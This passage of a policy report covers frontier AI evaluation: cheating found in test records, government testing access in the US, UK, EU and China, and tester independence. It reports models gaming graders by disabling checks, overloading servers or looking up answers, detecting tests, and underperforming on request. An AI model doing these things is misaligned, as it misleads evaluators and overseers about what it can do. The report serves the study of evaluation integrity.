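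CAISI searched the records of its past tests for solution contamination, in which an agent obtains an answer, and grader gaming, in which an agent satisfies the automatic scoring without solving the problem. NIST published the results in December 2025.

| Benchmark | Shortcut | Share of records with a success from it |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
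| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling a check in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's private version | Overloading a server instead of exploiting its flaw | 4.8% |

There were too many records for people to read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that three AI models scored each record against a list of known shortcuts. People then confirmed the successful cases, but this process may have missed others, so the figures are minimums.

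Most of these rates are too low to change a ranking. The 4.8% on CVE-Bench could change the order of closely ranked models, and that test was partly private, so secrecy alone does not prevent the problem. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common, among Chinese models as well as American ones. The models CAISI names as successful were all American, but it also tested more American models. CAISI's *Background* points out that such successes make comparisons unfair to models that stick to the intended task.

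Shortcuts have since had a much larger effect on at least one result. In June 2026 the independent evaluator METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

| How METR counts attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
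| Left out | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

The first and last figures differ by a factor of at least 24, and METR considered none of them reliable. Leaving out the suspect attempts did not help much, because it removed all the data on several of the longest tasks. The 95% interval for the middle estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.

In July, Britain's AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not consistently try more often, which suggests that how a developer trains its models matters more than their capability. AISI reviews records by hand before it publishes a capability score, and believes that no successful cheating has inflated its published results.

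A model may also detect that it is being tested. METR observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its score can be a poor guide to how it will behave in use.

### Comparison with NIST's face recognition test

The table compares the rules of NIST's test with those of the two language model tests.

| | NIST's face recognition test | Arena | SWE-bench Verified |
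|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the test data | NIST, for nearly all the photographs | Users write the prompts, and developers see those sent to their models | Anyone |
| Number of tries | One every four months | As many private versions as Arena has room for | Unlimited |
| Are failures published? | Yes, though older results leave the main pages | Yes for public models, no for private versions | Only if the developer or another tester chooses |
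| Is the tested system the one on sale? | Often a prototype | Yes, or it must be shortly | Not necessarily |

NIST has the strictest rules on secrecy, repeated attempts and failures. Arena is now better than NIST at ensuring that customers can get the tested system, because it tightened its rule on this after Llama 4. An outside tester can run SWE-bench Verified on the public version of a model, but that does not remove the answers from the model's training data.

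Even with rules as strict as NIST's, a tester of language models would still have to read records of the models' actions to find out which successes came from shortcuts.

Chinese and American developers get similar publicity from high scores. IT之家 opened its September report with the Chinese newcomers to Arena's front-end coding list, where Alibaba's new model had entered in fourth place, though it warned readers to treat differences within the margin of error as ties. Meta used Llama 4 for the same kind of publicity.

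In the first three months of 2025, Singh and colleagues found about 50 privately tested model versions from American companies on Arena and only two from Chinese ones. In February of that year, the best Chinese model was 5 points behind the best American one on Arena. Arena itself estimated that luck in private testing could add 11 points to a score, which is enough to create or hide a 5-point lead. Arena's current rules do not require developers to disclose how many versions they tried.

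## Government access to frontier models for testing

The public can compare models only after their developers announce or release them. Governments can test some models earlier. The United States and Britain do so by agreement with the developers and publish only part of what they learn.

### Who may test

| Tester | Which models | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | American models by agreement, and any open-weight model | Before and after release | Selected reports |
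| US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies | Models that developers volunteer for hacking tests | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No test details, since the tests are classified |
| UK AISI | Models by agreement, and any open-weight model | Before and after release | Overall trends and some reports on named models |
| European Union's AI Office | The most capable models on the EU market, by law | Once they are on the market | No required publication of scores |
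| Chinese regulators | Services for the Chinese public | Before launch | A list of registered services, without scores |
| International network of institutes | Models chosen for joint exercises | Mostly after release | Methods and lessons, without a ranking |

CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often supply versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, and that experts from other agencies can take part in the testing. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Its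 public reports on Chinese models cover only a small part of that work.

In June, President Trump created a second process through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency must develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The three agencies must consult NIST, but NIST does not run the process.

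Little else about this process is public. When the administration finalized the tests in August, an official did not say what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Around the end of October, the White House refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them and reached an agreement in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

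The UK AI Security Institute has published more, but its broadest report, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, says it does not aim to "compare specific models or developers". The report draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems and shows how the best score in each field has risen. It puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, but it relied on other organizations' data for that estimate. The institute has since named models in its studies of hacking, so it can compare specific models when it wants to.

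The EU has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The AI Office can demand access to a model and, if necessary, its source code. The power to fine developers dates from August 2026.

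China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to assess the security of services that could influence public opinion and to register them. These checks focus on the content a service produces, including political content. State-linked bodies such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the Shanghai AI Laboratory also test models.

China does not belong to the network of institutes that the United States, Britain, the EU and seven other countries formed in November 2024. The network runs joint exercises to find common ways of testing. The first used Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had already published, so the institutes did not need special access.

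### Unequal access between rivals

CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without anyone's permission. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud machines, so DeepSeek could not see the tasks or change the model during the test. A Chinese institute can do the same with American open-weight models, but the strongest American models are closed. The institute could use those only as a customer, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in mainland China.

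The American government can restrict access further. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop exporting Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled access to both, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Fable 5's shutdown was apparently temporary, since the model led Arena's ranking in September. While such an order is in force, a foreign tester cannot use the model even as a paying customer.

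Customers also get models with the safeguards on, unlike the ones CAISI tests. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and the leading American models scored 76%. If a Chinese tester ran the same tasks and the American models' safeguards blocked a random 40% of them, the American score would fall to about 46%. On CAISI's scale, with American progress of 58 points a month, the results would be as follows.

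| Tester | American score | Ratio of odds to K3's | K3's lag on this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, safeguards off | 76% | 6.7 | 5.7 months |
| Chinese, safeguards on | 46% | 1.8 | 1.7 months |

Both testers could work carefully and still report lags that differ by four months. The American figure would better measure what the companies had built, and the Chinese figure would better measure what a customer could get the models to do.

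The American advantage depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on K3 four days before its weights were due and said the model's hosting had limited them to a few tests. If Moonshot had never promised the weights, the results from those few tests might have been all that either government could publish.

Neither side can measure the other's unreleased models. Mythos Preview appeared in comparisons before the public could use it, but models that no company has announced appear in none. If American developers hold a finished model back for a time a before announcing it, and Chinese developers hold theirs back for a time c, the lag between the models inside the companies is

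internal lag = public lag + a − c.

If the public lag were five months, the American delay three months and the Chinese delay one month, the internal lag would be seven months. CAISI can learn something about the American delay from its agreements, but nothing about the Chinese delay.

Testing before release can shorten the public lag between American and Chinese models. If the 30-day window delayed every American release by a month and Chinese releases stayed on schedule, China would appear a month closer without having improved. The White House had first proposed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, and postponed a signing ceremony over worries about American competitiveness. A 90-day delay could have taken three months off the public lag. The effect would be smaller if companies used the same weeks for their own final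 tests.

### Which of NIST's biometric practices carry over

Keeping test data secret works well for open-weight models but less well for closed ones, because CAISI usually reaches those through cloud services, which can expose the tasks to the developer. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments. If the model ran in one, the tasks could stay off the developer's ordinary servers, but outsiders would learn even less about the test than they do about NIST's secret photographs.

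Secret tasks also take a lot of work to produce. Police and border agencies had already taken most of the photographs that NIST uses, but experts have to write hacking challenges and biology questions. The UK AI Security Institute's private chemistry and biology tests contain just over 280 questions each. For a model that answers half of them correctly, chance alone gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, compared with a quarter of a point for the 154,000 searches in NIST's 2018 test. Halving the margin would take about four times as many questions. Testers also have to replace any task that leaks, and a leaked hacking or biology task might help someone do harm.

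A fixed interface like the one in NIST's face recognition test is easy to copy for AI testing, but it can have a different effect there. In NIST's test, the developer is responsible for everything behind the interface and can prepare it for the best possible result. CAISI instead runs every model in the same simple agent program, which is fair in one sense but leaves out the tools that developers and others build around a model. The UK institute found that in late 2024 the best outside tools raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40% over the best model with a basic agent. The difference had shrunk in its latest tests.

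To follow NIST's method more closely, the tester could supply a virtual computer and instructions, and the developer could supply the model and its own agent program. The tester could then publish two results for each model. A result with the common agent would compare the models with the same tools, and a result with the developer's agent would reduce the risk that poor elicitation made a foreign model look weak. To keep the tasks secret, the model and the developer's program would have to run on the tester's machines without a network connection. A closed-model company might refuse, because it would have to hand over its weights.

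Elicitation raises another problem that hardly exists in face recognition, where vendors want high scores and NIST can trust them to submit their best effort. An AI developer may prefer a low score on a dangerous ability if a high one leads to government review. The UK institute found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, though it had seen no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. Testers of dangerous abilities therefore have to check whether a model is underperforming, for instance by training it further to see whether its score jumps.

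Repeated open entry is harder to apply to language models. Any face recognition company can send NIST an algorithm every four months, while CAISI chooses which models to test. Four months would also be too long between tests of language models. At 58 points a month, the American frontier would gain 232 points in that time, nearly quadrupling the odds of solving a task. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro only 99 days after K3. A tester could instead accept each model once, at its release, which would prevent developers from tuning many versions to the same tasks.

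Open entry would also be expensive. Storing K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at one byte each would fill the memory of about 20 H200 chips, one of the types CAISI used for DeepSeek V4, and running the model would take more. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI could limit the number of entries with a cheap qualifying test, as NIST did for face searches in October.

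Publishing results under the developer's name carries over easily to AI models that are already on sale. NIST makes face recognition companies agree to publication before it accepts their software, and a government tester could ask the same of AI developers. Some would decline, perhaps to avoid revealing an unreleased model or letting customers read that it is good at hacking. Some secrecy also serves the public, since criminals could use a high hacking score to choose which open-weight model to download. A tester can reduce this danger by publishing a general score without the tasks or the successful attacks, and by telling affected software companies before publication.

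Foreign entry has changed more than any other testing practice. Yitu and Megvii sent their software to an American agency because a good rank helped them sell. A Chinese developer that publishes its language model's weights is included in CAISI's comparison whether it wants to be or not. It cannot see most of the results before readers do, and it cannot correct a bad setup. CAISI could offer foreign developers part of what NIST offers vendors by letting them check their model's settings on sample tasks before the real test. That would keep the real tasks secret and make it harder to blame a low score on the tester.

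### Independence

Like CAISI, NIST's face recognition program belongs to the Commerce Department, but its rules set in advance what it would publish, which made unwelcome results easier to report. CAISI and its superiors can decide case by case what to publish.

In a NIST study in October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems, including Meta's Llama, at a conference in Virginia. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on reporting by *WIRED*, says that NIST never published the finished report. People familiar with the matter said NIST withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former staff member said that publishing such work had also been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined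 to comment.

The account depends on anonymous sources and does not suggest that anyone changed the findings. If it is right, officials stayed silent without being asked because they anticipated the new administration's wishes. A fixed publication date might have helped in that case, but a promise not to interfere would not have.

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and K3, in July, with American models included for comparison. By November it had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported. It is not clear whether officials had made an exception for reports on Chinese models in July. If they had, American readers would have kept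 learning about the weaknesses of Chinese models but not about new dangers in American ones.

Politicians from both parties objected to the halt. In a letter on 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish. He praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models and said its research helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The senior Democrat on the House China committee complained in August. Budd's argument would be a weaker reason to publish a report that ranked a Chinese model first, and such a report would be the real test of CAISI's independence.

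ABC News also reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the arrangement could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, since a better-funded center could run better tests and still have less freedom to publish the results.

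Lutnick's order to Anthropic points to a different conflict, because the secretary who oversees CAISI can also stop a company from exporting its models. A company that gives CAISI an unreleased model with its safeguards off is showing the model's most dangerous abilities to a department that can restrict the company's sales. There is no public evidence that CAISI's tests led to the order, but a company might cooperate less if it feared that testing could lead to one.

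The NSA's process has the same weakness, but more severely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the agency both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes having government-contracted research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, help assess the models. These centers take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities and technical staff. They could catch technical mistakes, but they would be less convincing as neutral judges between the United States and China because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work.

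A public register would take little work and help guard against selective publication. CAISI could list each released model when it begins a test and set a date for publishing the results. If it later withheld a report, outsiders would at least know that the report was missing and which country's model it covered.

### Voluntary or compulsory testing

Supporters of voluntary testing can point out that developers already give CAISI unreleased models and remove safeguards for testing. NIST says it wrote the agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with the technology. Developers might cooperate less willingly if a law required testing, and a slow review could delay useful products. Trump's order expressly rules out its use to create a licensing requirement.

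However, companies can decline to join a voluntary program, or leave it when they dislike the results. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, criticized the order for continuing to let companies release powerful models. TechTarget raises the opposite doubt, that companies seeking government contracts may not feel free to refuse. If so, the program would put pressure on those companies but not on other developers, regardless of what their models can do.

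In September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a further voluntary accord with Trump. It calls for internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. The auditors would check whether a company's controls work, so their reports might not contain comparable scores.

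No American federal law yet requires developers to submit models for testing. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would have the Department of Energy test advanced models before release. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not give the state access to their models. California was still working out how to implement the law in November 2026, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). Britain's government promised in July 2024 to set requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but had introduced no bill to do so by the end of 2025.

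For comparing capability, the best argument for compulsory testing is complete coverage. Amazon, Apple and Google could stay out of NIST's face recognition test, and nobody could tell how good their software was. A law could require every large developer to take part and the tester to publish every result for a released model. The law would also need to fund the testing, because a center with $10 million a year could become a bottleneck for the whole industry.

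An American law could not compel access to a closed model that a Chinese company offers only in China, and a Chinese law could not compel access to most closed American models. The EU's AI Act covers both countries' most capable models if their developers offer them in Europe, so the EU's AI Office could run the same tests on both under the same conditions, without relying on either government. But the office's job is to enforce safety rules, and the Act protects companies' confidential information, so the office may never publish a ranking. It also has little power over a company that keeps its best model out of Europe.
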